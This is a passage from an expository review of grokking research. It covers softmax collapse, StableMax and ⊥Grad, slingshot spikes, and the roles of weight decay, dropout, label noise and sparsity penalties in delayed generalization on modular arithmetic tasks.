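3. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the correct logit is also 0, when it should be −3 × 10⁻⁸.
4. The gradients for the two wrong logits need no such subtraction from 1, so they stay at 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each.

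Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It starts when an example's margin, which is roughly the correct logit's lead over all the others combined, passes 16.6. In float64, which has about sixteen digits of precision, the limit is 36.7. Beyond the limit, the example's gradient no longer pushes the correct logit up and only very slightly pushes the wrong ones down.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether this stops generalization by training networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. Held-out accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier with less training data, because a small training set is easier to fit. With 40% of the table, it came before held-out accuracy had improved at all, even in float64. When they removed the gradient for the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onward in a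 network that was already generalizing, its progress stopped in much the same way.

More training data is a plausible reason why Power and colleagues' network generalized and Nanda and colleagues' did not, because these results suggest that it lets a network learn more of the rule before collapse. No experiment has confirmed this by varying the differences between the two set-ups one at a time.

Making the training data harder to memorize can also help a network generalize. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual 113-digit encoding of each number with a random string of 14 binary digits. Training and held-out accuracy then rose together without a regularizer.

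### Two remedies and a repair

The first remedy that Prieto and colleagues tried was StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

StableMax converts the logits 9, −9 and −9 to 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer gets a probability of 98%, whereas softmax gives it a value that rounds to 1. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks with two hidden layers grokked three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the table. Such networks had stayed at chance with softmax. The weight norm rose substantially while the StableMax networks generalized, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. Their output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of networks trained with weight decay, although Prieto and colleagues call this evidence "very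 superficial".

Their other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights. If g is the gradient and θ the list of weights, the optimizer uses

g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), that part is (−1.2, −1.6), which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). This remainder is at right angles to the weights, so a small step along it turns them and barely changes their length. A transformer trained with ⊥Grad on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorizing. On addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than weight decay at the best of several strengths.

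Neither remedy tests the rounding explanation in isolation, because StableMax also changes how much larger logits reduce the loss, and ⊥Grad also holds the weight norm nearly constant, a form of regularization without an explicit penalty. The remedies also don't improve training in general. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, and ⊥Grad made little difference.

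Barron and colleagues tested this more cleanly by keeping the ordinary cross-entropy but rewriting the code so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard code, held-out accuracy reached 61% at around step 1,250, when the margin hit the float32 limit, and then fell to 23%. With the repaired code, it kept rising to 85%. Rounding therefore reduced held-out accuracy in this case, but the experiment does not show whether the repaired network would eventually have reached 100%.

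### Slingshots

The drop to 23% began with a sudden spike in the training loss. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak et al., 2022) had already described such spikes. According to Barron and colleagues' summary of that paper, networks trained on modular addition with Adam alternated between long periods of almost no loss and sudden spikes, and held-out accuracy jumped when the loss spiked.

Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to softmax collapse. When every example is past the rounding limit, the gradients nearly vanish, and Adam's running estimate of their usual size shrinks. Eventually a few examples slip back below the limit, and their gradients return. Adam divides them by an estimate that is now far too small, so the weights take a large step and the loss jumps. The spikes disappeared with the repaired code.

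Whether a slingshot helps depends on what else controls the weights:

- Some networks have layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, just before the output. The spikes make the weights before it larger without changing the logits. Later steps then change these weights by a smaller percentage, much as if the learning rate had been lowered.
- With weight decay, the spikes only do harm. On addition modulo 31, networks with the standard code averaged 94% held-out accuracy, compared with 100% for the repaired code.
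- With neither layer normalization nor decay, a single spike can undo most of the progress, as it did on a² + b².

Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots can lead to generalization without weight decay by pushing a network out of full collapse. The same thing might have happened in Power and colleagues' division run, but neither paper tested this.

### Does weight decay work by preventing collapse?

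Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly stops the weights from growing and prevents the rounding errors that follow. Decay limits the logits, and Barron and colleagues derive the limit from AdamW's update rule, which divides each gradient by its usual size plus a small constant ε. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the steps stay the same size even as the gradients shrink. Once the gradients fall below ε, the steps shrink too, and decay can balance them. Because the gradients shrink in proportion to e^(−margin), the margin stops growing at about ln(1/ε).

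At the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, that is 18.4, slightly above the float32 limit of 16.6, so decay stops the growth just too late to prevent collapse. Yet the networks trained on addition modulo 31 with the standard code averaged 94% held-out accuracy. If decay helped only by preventing collapse, they should have done much worse.

Three other results suggest that decay does more:

- Pracher and colleagues' networks used a squared-error loss, which has no softmax to collapse, and weight decay still determined when they generalized.
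- With the repaired code, Barron and colleagues' networks reached 85% on a² + b² without decay and 100% with it. The two experiments used different values of ε, so decay may not account for the whole difference.
- Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, found a case in which rounding errors seemed to help. Truong held the weight norm 25% above its usual value at generalization, in a network trained on addition modulo 59. In float32, where 31% of the training examples had collapsed, the network generalized after about 25,000 steps. In float64 it had not generalized by step 60,000.

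Prieto and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence that collapse can prevent generalization, but weight decay does more than prevent collapse.

### Margin maximization

Even without an explicit penalty, gradient descent favors some solutions that fit the data over others. Lyu and Li (2020) proved this in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by a fixed power of c. According to Prieto and colleagues, the normalized margin of such networks, which is the margin corrected for the size of the weights, keeps increasing after they have fitted all their training examples.

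The solution with the largest margin for a given weight size is also the one that needs the smallest weights for a given margin. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore favors the same kind of solution as weight decay does in the circuit-efficiency account. If the rule is the more efficient solution, both favor it. Gradient descent's preference is a form of implicit regularization, since it comes from the optimizer and the loss rather than an added penalty.

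The preference can take an extremely long time to have an effect. In a model with one weight w and a loss of e^(−w), the slope shrinks as w grows, so after t steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, w is only about ln t. After a million steps, it is 13.8. Adam rescales the shrinking gradients, which avoids most of the slowdown but soon leads to softmax collapse. With settings common in grokking experiments, including a learning rate of 0.001, w would pass the float32 limit of 16.6 after roughly 17,000 steps.

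Lyu and Li's theorem covers a broad class of networks, but it assumes exact arithmetic and does not establish that the largest-margin solution is the true rule. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the updates aligned with the weights, not how the normalized margin changed, so their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

### Initial weights and weight norm

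Without a penalty, the size of the starting weights can determine whether a network generalizes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) minimized the training loss at different fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. The training loss was near zero above a certain norm and rose steeply as the norm fell below it. Held-out loss was lowest near that same norm and rose on both sides. The paper calls the range where held-out loss is lowest the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with much larger weights can fit its training data without ever coming near this range.

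The first test used a small "student" network that learned to copy a fixed "teacher" network from 100 examples. When the student's initial weights were half their standard size, it generalized quickly at every decay strength. When they were twice the standard size, it never generalized without decay, generalized late with weak decay, and generalized quickly with strong decay. If only decay of strength γ acts on the weights, their norm takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ to shrink from w₀ to w_c. The measured times were also inversely proportional to γ.

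Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on ordinary tasks by using fewer examples and larger starting weights. With 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images of handwritten digits, held-out accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the images. On film reviews, a network with starting weights six times the standard size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, though the improvement was weaker than in arithmetic. For a network predicting a property of molecules, tripling the starting weights produced a sharp drop in held-out error at around step 10,000. That experiment used no weight decay, so some implicit regularization must have contributed.

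The same idea also works in reverse. On a toy addition task, holding the weights at a small norm almost eliminated the delay.

The norm cannot be the whole explanation, because Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks generalized while their norms rose. Truong found that, with cross-entropy, the norm matters mostly because larger weights produce larger logits. In networks trained on addition modulo 59, holding the norm 15% above the value it usually has at generalization delayed generalization from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Truong then divided the logits by 1.5 before computing the loss, which returned them to about their original size without changing the norm, and the networks generalized at step 4,700. By Truong's estimate, restoring the original logit size removed 83% of the extra delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. The time needed to memorize barely changed.

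With a squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so this explanation does not apply. A higher norm still caused a delay, but a smaller one, and Truong does not identify the cause.

### From fixed to learned features

If a network's starting weights are large enough, it can also fit the training data with tiny relative changes to them, leaving its internal features almost as they were at the start. Researchers call this lazy training. A network with fixed features can fit an addition table, but it may lack the periodic features that the Fourier algorithm needs. On this account, grokking happens when the features finally begin to change.

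The evidence comes mainly from shallow networks with a squared-error loss. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports that Kumar and colleagues found a form of grokking in such networks without any explicit penalty. Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved that a sharp change from fixed to learned features can produce grokking under idealized conditions with small weight decay.

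Prieto and colleagues tested how far this extends by multiplying a network's outputs by a constant, which controls how lazy its training is. In shallow networks with a squared-error loss, the constant changed the length of the delay. With cross-entropy and no regularizer, no value of the constant produced grokking. They attribute this failure to softmax collapse.

Deeper networks with a squared-error loss also failed at every value. These networks have no softmax, so softmax collapse cannot be the reason. Something else must sometimes keep an unregularized network from learning the rule, at least within the time allowed.

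### Penalizing large activations

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, limit the growth of a network's internal values instead of its weights. Their method does add an explicit penalty, but it addresses the same runaway growth as ⊥Grad. If h is the list of d values that a hidden layer computes before its nonlinear function, the penalty is

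(λ/d)(‖h‖ − √d)².

It pulls the length of h toward √d without directly opposing changes in h's direction. In two-layer networks trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, held-out accuracy passed 90% after about 2,460 epochs, compared with 15,540 under what Tiwari and colleagues call strong weight decay. The gain was smaller for a transformer on the same task (5,200 epochs against 8,000) and for a 10-million-parameter language model learning three-digit addition (9,800 steps against 22,500).

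The sixfold gain probably overstates the advantage over weight decay. The "strong" decay was λ = 0.1, a tenth of the usual strength in AdamW experiments. Kataria found that making decay ten times stronger cut the time by a factor of 4.4, which would bring 15,540 epochs down to about 3,500. The paper reporting the sixfold gain also gives two different figures for the penalty, 2,460 epochs in one table and 6,167 in another, with no stated change in the set-up.

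The finished circuits differed. Networks trained with the stronger weight decay concentrated on two or three frequencies, and their neurons formed noisy groups. The network trained with the activation penalty used all 48 available frequencies, with a group of about ten neurons for each, and these neurons responded very little to other frequencies. This made its individual neurons easier to label. Both kinds of network reached 100% held-out accuracy.

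The penalty also flattens the loss around the solution and spreads the hidden values over more dimensions, so it is not clear which of its effects speeds up learning. Tiwari and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

### Grokking outside neural networks

Grokking does not require a network that builds circuits. Miller and colleagues produced it in linear regression, which has one weight per input feature and no hidden layers. They trained the model on two points, each with one useful feature and three irrelevant ones, and penalized large weights. The starting weights were 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the others. Held-out accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, then caught up by around epoch 2,000.

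They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which make predictions from how similar a new input is to the training examples. Training adjusts how quickly similarity falls off with distance, balancing the fit to the data against a measure of complexity. One task was to find the parity of three digits hidden among 37 irrelevant inputs. These models did not need unusual starting values to grok.

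Grokking disappeared in both kinds of model when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity term. They conclude that it may occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity. Their results support the claim that this balance is sufficient for grokking, with the fit improving quickly and complexity falling more slowly. An explicit complexity term is not necessary, however, because some neural networks grok without one. In those networks, margin maximization or another implicit preference may take its place.

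### Choosing the solution or speeding it up

Prieto and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent leads to generalization by default on these tasks unless softmax collapse stops it. If so, explicit regularizers mostly speed up generalization that would have happened anyway. Weight decay has a larger role in Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency theory.

Experiments that shorten the delay without a penalty support the first view. In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 97 without weight decay, and it generalized after 39,890 steps. They then added to each gradient five times the average of the last 100 gradients, which amplifies the directions that stay consistent from step to step. With this change, the network generalized after 2,940 steps. Adding a small amount of weight decay as well reduced this to about 790. The network could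 learn the rule without a penalty, and both changes only made it do so sooner.

The failures are harder to interpret because some may only reflect the limited training time. Miller and colleagues' linear models and Gaussian processes needed the complexity term, and Prieto and colleagues' deeper networks with squared error did not generalize without a regularizer. Implicit biases such as margin maximization can take far longer to have an effect than any of these runs lasted.

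A better test would be to train unregularized networks with the repaired cross-entropy on small training sets, using many seeds and training for much longer. Barron and colleagues' run on a² + b² comes closest, but its 85% accuracy is consistent with either view.

The dispute also depends on what counts as the same solution. Even if an explicit regularizer only speeds up the move from memorization to the rule, it may still determine how the network carries out the rule. Tiwari and colleagues' networks all learned to add, but the penalty determined whether they used three frequencies or 48.

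## Dropout, noise and batch normalization

Unlike weight decay, which acts on a network's weights, dropout disturbs its computation. At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each output's average the same. At p = 0.5, for example, a unit that would normally add 10 to a logit adds either 0 or 20. After training, all units stay on.

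### What dropout penalizes

With a squared-error loss and dropout on the last hidden layer, there is an exact formula for the average effect. If xᵢ is what unit i contributes to an output and y is the target, the expected loss is

(y − Σxᵢ)² + (p/(1 − p)) Σxᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty much like weight decay, but on the units' contributions instead of the weights. Suppose the output should be 1 and p = 0.5. If one unit supplies all of it, the penalty is 1. If a hundred units supply 0.01 each, the penalty is 0.01. The formula isn't exact for cross-entropy, but a logit still varies less from step to step when many units each supply a small part of it.

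Dropout might disfavor memorization because a stored answer that depends on a few units disappears whenever those units are off. Doshi and colleagues apply this argument to modular addition. With modulus p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons has about ten per frequency and can still work when dropout turns some of them off.

The formula doesn't distinguish a rule from a stored answer, however, and a network can also spread a stored answer across several units. If any one of m units is enough to produce the answer, the answer is lost only when all of them are off, which happens with probability pᵐ. Three copies keep that below 1% at a dropout rate of 0.2, and seven copies do so at 0.5. Dropout therefore makes memorization require more units but doesn't prevent it. It favors the rule only if making the rule redundant takes fewer extra units than making the stored answers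 redundant. That is plausible for modular addition, because an extra neuron at one frequency helps with every pair in the table, while an extra copy of a stored answer helps with only one.

### Memorizing under dropout

The first evidence came from image recognition. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) compared dropout, weight decay and several kinds of noise on real and random labels. Dropout best hindered networks from fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on real ones, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs.

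Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks trained with dropout make backup copies. They trained networks on handwritten digits at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with either true or completely random labels, then switched off more and more units in the trained networks. Both kinds of network kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of units switched off reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates.

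We would expect this if memorizing networks make just enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training. The copies also made training harder, since networks with random labels took longer to train and fitted their labels less well at higher dropout rates.

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, ran a similar test on addition modulo 53. They trained a network with weight decay on half of the addition table and then applied dropout to saved versions. At epoch 1,000, when held-out accuracy had started to rise, even low dropout rates reduced it. At about epoch 1,500, once the network generalized, rates below 0.2 made little difference, and accuracy held up fairly well until about 0.5. So the network's learned rule is redundant even when training doesn't require redundancy. The test can't show that memorized answers are more fragile, because it measured only held-out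 accuracy, which was near zero during memorization at every dropout rate.

### Dropout in place of weight decay

Nanda and colleagues tested whether dropout alone leads a network to learn the rule. In their one-layer transformer, they replaced weight decay with dropout on the 512 neurons of the middle layer, at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with three random seeds each. All the networks at 0.2 and 0.5 grokked. The paper does not list any of the networks at 0.8, where only about 102 neurons are active at each step, as generalizing.

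Dropout, like weight decay, can therefore produce grokking in this set-up. Nanda and colleagues suggest that both methods work because they favor spreading out the computation, which the Fourier algorithm requires. But networks trained with dropout seemed to take much longer to grok, and those with a dropout rate of 0.2 were still slightly worse at the end. They averaged 99.7% accuracy over the whole table, with a loss of 0.215. If the correct answers added almost nothing to that loss, the wrong answers had a loss of about 70 each on average, so their logits must have been roughly 70 higher than those of the correct answers. Weight decay would have limited the size of the logits, but dropout did not.

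Adding dropout to weight decay can speed up generalization. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) studied a physics task instead of arithmetic. The Ising model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, with an energy that depends on how many neighboring spins agree. They trained networks to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy ranges. Starting the weights at seven times their usual size produced a long grokking delay.

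A dropout rate of just 0.04 sped up generalization and removed the grokking delay, the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing. Above about 0.05, the networks also fitted their training data more slowly, so training and held-out accuracy rose together. A shorter grokking delay can therefore come partly from slower memorization. Networks in this experiment became sparse as they grokked without dropout, but the number of neurons in use stayed roughly constant with it.

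The different results on speed don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and training setups differed. Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay and used much higher dropout rates, while Hutchison and Yevick kept weight decay throughout.

### Noise in the weights and updates

Power and colleagues also tested two other kinds of noise in their comparison on S₅. The first added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight whenever the network computed an answer. The second added a random number to every weight update. With their learning rate of 0.001, this moved each weight by about 0.001 per step, about as much as a typical Adam step. Over 100,000 steps, these random moves would add up to about 0.3 per weight if nothing pulled the weight back.

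Noise helped, but less than weight decay. Power and colleagues suggest that noise leads training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. They draw no separate conclusion about their 10% dropout.

The reasoning works as follows. If L is the loss and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of σ, the expected loss is approximately

L + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures of L along each weight).

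Noise thus acts as a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. At σ = 0.01, the curvature is multiplied by only 0.00005, so the penalty matters most when the ordinary loss is already close to zero, as it is after memorization. But the penalty favors the rule only if the rule lies in a flatter region than the memorizing solution. Power and colleagues planned to test whether flatness goes with generalization on these tasks, but this comparison doesn't measure that.

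### Training with wrong labels

A network can answer a correctly labeled training example by recalling it or by applying the rule. Wrong labels let us tell which it did. If the training set contains the false equation 3 + 8 = 50, a network that answers 50 has memorized it, while a network that answers 11 is following the rule.

Doshi and colleagues used this to measure memorization and generalization in the same network. Their main network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and used squaring as its nonlinear function. It learned addition modulo 97 in 2,000 steps with AdamW and a squared-error loss. They varied the share of the addition table used for training, the share of wrong labels and the strength of the regularizer.

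They sorted the finished networks into six phases. "Inversion" means that held-out accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. The table gives the limits for 35% wrong labels:

| Phase | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Follows the rule and memorizes the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | 70% to 90% | Follows the rule and memorizes some wrong labels |
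| Full inversion | At least 90% | Below 70% | Follows the rule even where the label is wrong |
| Memorization | Below 90% | At least 90% | Memorizes everything |
| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Learns the rule, then loses it |
| Confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Never does well on either set |

A network that follows the rule everywhere matches about 65% of these training labels. The limit is set at 70% to allow for lucky guesses and random variation. The categories are less useful when few labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a network that learned none of the wrong labels would still score 95% in training and count as coexistence.

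In the most detailed case, the network trained on half of the table, about 4,700 pairs, of which some 1,650 had wrong labels. Its phase depended on the strength of weight decay:

- With no decay, it reached coexistence.
- At λ = 5, it reached partial inversion.
- At λ = 15, it reached full inversion.
- At λ = 20, it ended in forgetting.

These are very strong settings. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 5 shrinks every weight by 5% per step, fifty times as much as in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment.

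With regularization, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both sets with the wrong labels still memorized. It later unlearned those labels, and training accuracy fell to about the share of correct labels.

For training pairs with wrong labels, the network's logits had two peaks, one at the wrong label it had memorized and one at the true sum given by the rule. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label was higher. The two peaks were about equal at λ = 5, and the one at the wrong label had almost disappeared at λ = 15.

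At λ = 20, the network reached full inversion, but then its weights shrank toward zero and it lost the rule as well. Doshi and colleagues saw this forgetting only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and not in ReLU networks. Pracher and colleagues later found forgetting with plain gradient descent too.

Dropout moved the main network through a similar sequence, from coexistence to partial and then full inversion. Very high dropout rates led to confusion instead of forgetting. With so few neurons active at a time, the network could no longer memorize all the wrong labels, but it didn't learn the rule either.

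More data also helped the network resist wrong labels. When it trained on a large enough share of the table, partial inversion occurred without any explicit regularizer. When labels were mostly wrong or data was scarce, the network only memorized.

### Removing neurons one at a time

Doshi and colleagues removed neurons from the coexistence network one by one in order of IPR. The results tied low-IPR neurons, whose weights spread over many frequencies, to memorization and high-IPR neurons to the rule. When they removed the lowest-IPR neurons first, overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they removed the highest-IPR neurons first, accuracy on correctly labeled training pairs fell sooner than accuracy on the wrong labels, so the network had been using the rule for some of its training examples as well.

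The other phases show whether a regularizer suppresses memorized labels or removes them. In the partial-inversion network, removing high-IPR neurons made it recall more wrong labels, so the network had still stored those labels, but the rule had been overriding them. In the full-inversion network, the same removal brought back very few wrong labels because weight decay had left almost no low-IPR neurons.

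Low-IPR neurons memorize, but with little or no weight decay they also helped cancel the unwanted terms that the squaring function produces. Removing them could therefore affect the held-out loss even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Turning neurons into rule neurons, or turning them down

Weight decay and dropout both moved the network's neurons toward high IPR, and in full inversion almost no low-IPR neurons remained. Doshi and colleagues conclude that both methods turn memorizing neurons into generalizing ones.

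The IPR distributions compare whole networks, so they don't show what happened to individual neurons. IPR also ignores a neuron's size, so it can't distinguish a strong periodic neuron from one that has almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues tracked the size of each neuron's weights in a network trained with 10% wrong labels. Weight decay shrank most neurons toward zero, while a few grew. Those that grew were concentrated on one frequency, and correctly labeled examples caused nearly all of that growth. In that network, weight decay worked more by selecting neurons than by converting them.

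Batch normalization works differently. For each neuron, it takes the outputs h over the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation s, and applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

γ(h − μ)/s + β.

The number γ scales the neuron's signal. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization on 65% of the table, with 20% wrong labels and batches of 64. The distribution of IPR was nearly the same in both. With batch normalization, however, γ was large for high-IPR neurons and small for low-IPR ones. Low-IPR neurons remained even in full inversion, but their small γ weakened their signals.

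It is less clear how much batch normalization adds to the noise from small batches. Smaller batches made networks ignore more wrong labels even without normalization or an explicit regularizer. Doshi and colleagues report that normalization strengthened this effect. But in their example runs with 30% wrong labels and batches of 64, networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither all reached the same phases: coexistence when training on 40% of the table, partial inversion on 50% and full inversion on 80%.

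The batch-size comparison has a confounder too. All networks saw the training data about the same number of times. A network with batches of 8 therefore took 32 times as many steps as one with batches of 256, but its learning rate was only 5.7 times lower. The extra training may explain some of the apparent benefit of noise.

Batch normalization also seems to make networks more redundant on image tasks. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with it lost less accuracy when units were removed, and that their individual units were less selective for a single class.

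### Where dropout stops helping

Weight decay carried over to other networks much better than dropout did. Doshi and colleagues repeated their wrong-label experiments in several other set-ups:

- In two-layer ReLU networks, even moderate dropout led to confusion.
- In three-layer ReLU networks, a dropout rate of just 0.05 kept them from memorizing the training set in most settings, even after an extensive search for better training settings. Doshi and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.
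- In transformers, a small amount of dropout gave coexistence and somewhat higher IPR, but rates above 0.1 did not help.
- With cross-entropy instead of squared error, the main network needed very high dropout to grok or to ignore wrong labels.
- On handwritten digits with wrong labels, weight decay led to full inversion, while more dropout lowered both training and held-out accuracy.

Batch normalization was also less effective in three-layer networks, where it produced only coexistence. Periodic neurons near the output still had larger values of γ, but many low-IPR neurons remained at the input. Full inversion required weight decay in both these deeper networks and the transformers.

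The transformer result seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers grokked at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. However, their labels were all correct, and they applied dropout only to the middle-layer neurons. Doshi and colleagues trained their transformers for 3,000 steps in the weight-decay comparison. If their dropout runs were equally short, they could also have ended before the slow grokking that Nanda and colleagues describe.

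### Which labels a network fits first

Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on images learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. With modular addition, the order can be reversed. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, using the whole training set at each step. Early in training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. This held for three optimizers and for both small and large networks.

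Wang and colleagues trace the effect to repeated labels. In a correct addition table, no two pairs with the same first number have the same sum. With random labels, two pairs such as 3 + 8 and 3 + 20 may both get the label 50. Training on both pairs then moves the weights that connect 3 to 50 in the same direction, which speeds up early learning.

Liu and Lu give a more general explanation. They measured how much each update lowered the loss per example and found a larger drop for the smaller, wrongly labeled group. They argue that this depends on using the whole training set at each step, because small batches push the model less consistently toward any one wrong label.

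They also report the effect on handwritten digits, but chance can explain that result. After the first epoch with 5% wrong labels, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that had memorized nothing and missed the true digit 97.14% of the time would match a randomly chosen wrong label 97.14/9 = 10.79% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits. With 20% wrong labels, the same calculation predicts 10.79%, and they measured 10.75%. The modular addition result still holds, because each pair has 112 possible wrong labels and chance can account for less than 1% of matches.

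Fitting wrong labels early didn't help the networks learn the rule, and those with fewer wrong labels grokked sooner. By contrast, the noise in weights and updates did help.

### A rule hidden under memorized answers

Liu and Lu also tested whether heavily corrupted training prevents a network from learning the rule or only hides it. For each neuron in a trained ReLU network, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights.

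The filtered networks had near-perfect held-out accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong and only about 1,280 training pairs, a tenth of the table, had correct labels. When tested separately, the deleted part of the weights reproduced many of the wrong labels but generalized poorly. The networks had learned the rule, but memorized answers masked it before filtering.

Designing the filter requires knowing that the rule is periodic. But the filter doesn't change the waves' phases, which were set in training, and the Fourier algorithm works only if each neuron's input and output phases match. Random weights would not have matching phases, so the filter can't have created the rule by itself.

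Removing whole neurons never improved held-out accuracy nearly as much as filtering the whole network, and it helped mainly when few labels were wrong. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by IPR, and also by a measure of how much each could contribute to the output, and kept the subset that did best on separate validation pairs. Filtering the neurons they kept didn't close the gap, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule too.

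This qualifies Doshi and colleagues' division of neurons into memorizing and generalizing ones. Their network had nearly perfect held-out accuracy before they removed any neurons. The test therefore showed that the network could generalize without its low-IPR neurons, but those neurons may still have contained part of the rule. With heavier label noise, some neurons encode both the rule and memorized examples.

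Liu and Lu found a similar mixture in a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its accuracy on wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its held-out accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

A network classed as "memorization" in Doshi and colleagues' scheme may therefore still contain the rule in its weights, because the scheme classifies networks only by their answers. When stronger weight decay or dropout moves a network from memorization to inversion, it may be removing the answers that hide the rule as well as helping the network learn it. Accuracy alone can't separate these two effects.

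## Penalties on sparsity, rank and complexity

Weight decay penalizes the size of a network's weights. Other penalties target the number of weights the network uses, the rank of its weight matrices, or the amount of information needed to describe the weights. Each rewards a form of simplicity, but they can lead the same network to different solutions.

### What each penalty favors

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares:

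L = loss on the training data + β Σ|θᵢ|

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, an L1 penalty of strength β moves every weight toward zero by ηβ per step, whatever the weight's size. Small weights therefore reach zero or come within one step of it. Weight decay instead removes a fixed percentage of each weight per step, so its pull weakens as the weight shrinks.

Suppose a model has to satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), which uses both weights, while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0), which uses only w₁, the weight with the larger coefficient. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute values, therefore favors sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

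The nuclear norm applies to whole matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Each pattern has a strength, called a singular value and written σᵢ. The rank of the matrix is the number of patterns with nonzero strength, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths:

‖W‖* = Σσᵢ

The nuclear norm is in effect an L1 penalty on the strengths, so it favors matrices of low rank. Low rank and sparsity are different properties, as two 10 × 10 matrices show:

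| | Every entry is 1 | 3.16 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 100 | 31.6 |
| Sum of singular values (nuclear norm) | 10 | 31.6 |
| Rank | 1 | 10 |

Weight decay treats the two matrices alike. L1 favors the diagonal one, and the nuclear norm favors the one full of 1s.

A description-length penalty counts information. The best model is the one that minimizes

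H(data | model) + C(model),

where H is the number of bits needed to recover the training answers once the model is known, and C is the number of bits needed to write down the model. A network that stores every answer makes H zero but raises C by as much, so it saves nothing. A short rule makes H zero at a much lower cost. This penalty rewards any kind of regularity in the weights, but nobody can compute C exactly, so a practical version needs a substitute.

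### Conflicting results on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty in their one-layer transformer. They tried strengths of 1, 10 and 100, with three random seeds each, and none of the networks grokked. They speculate that L1 concentrates the computation in few neurons, which spreads it over more frequencies and so works against the Fourier algorithm.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found the opposite. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The network grokked whether the penalty was L1, nuclear-norm or the ordinary one on squared weights. In each case, a weaker penalty or a lower learning rate lengthened the delay before generalization. With L1, the sum of squared weights rose while the network generalized, as it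 did in Prieto and colleagues' networks without weight decay.

The way the optimizer handled the penalty doesn't explain the difference, because both groups added L1 to the loss and used a version of Adam, which rescaled the penalty's gradient.

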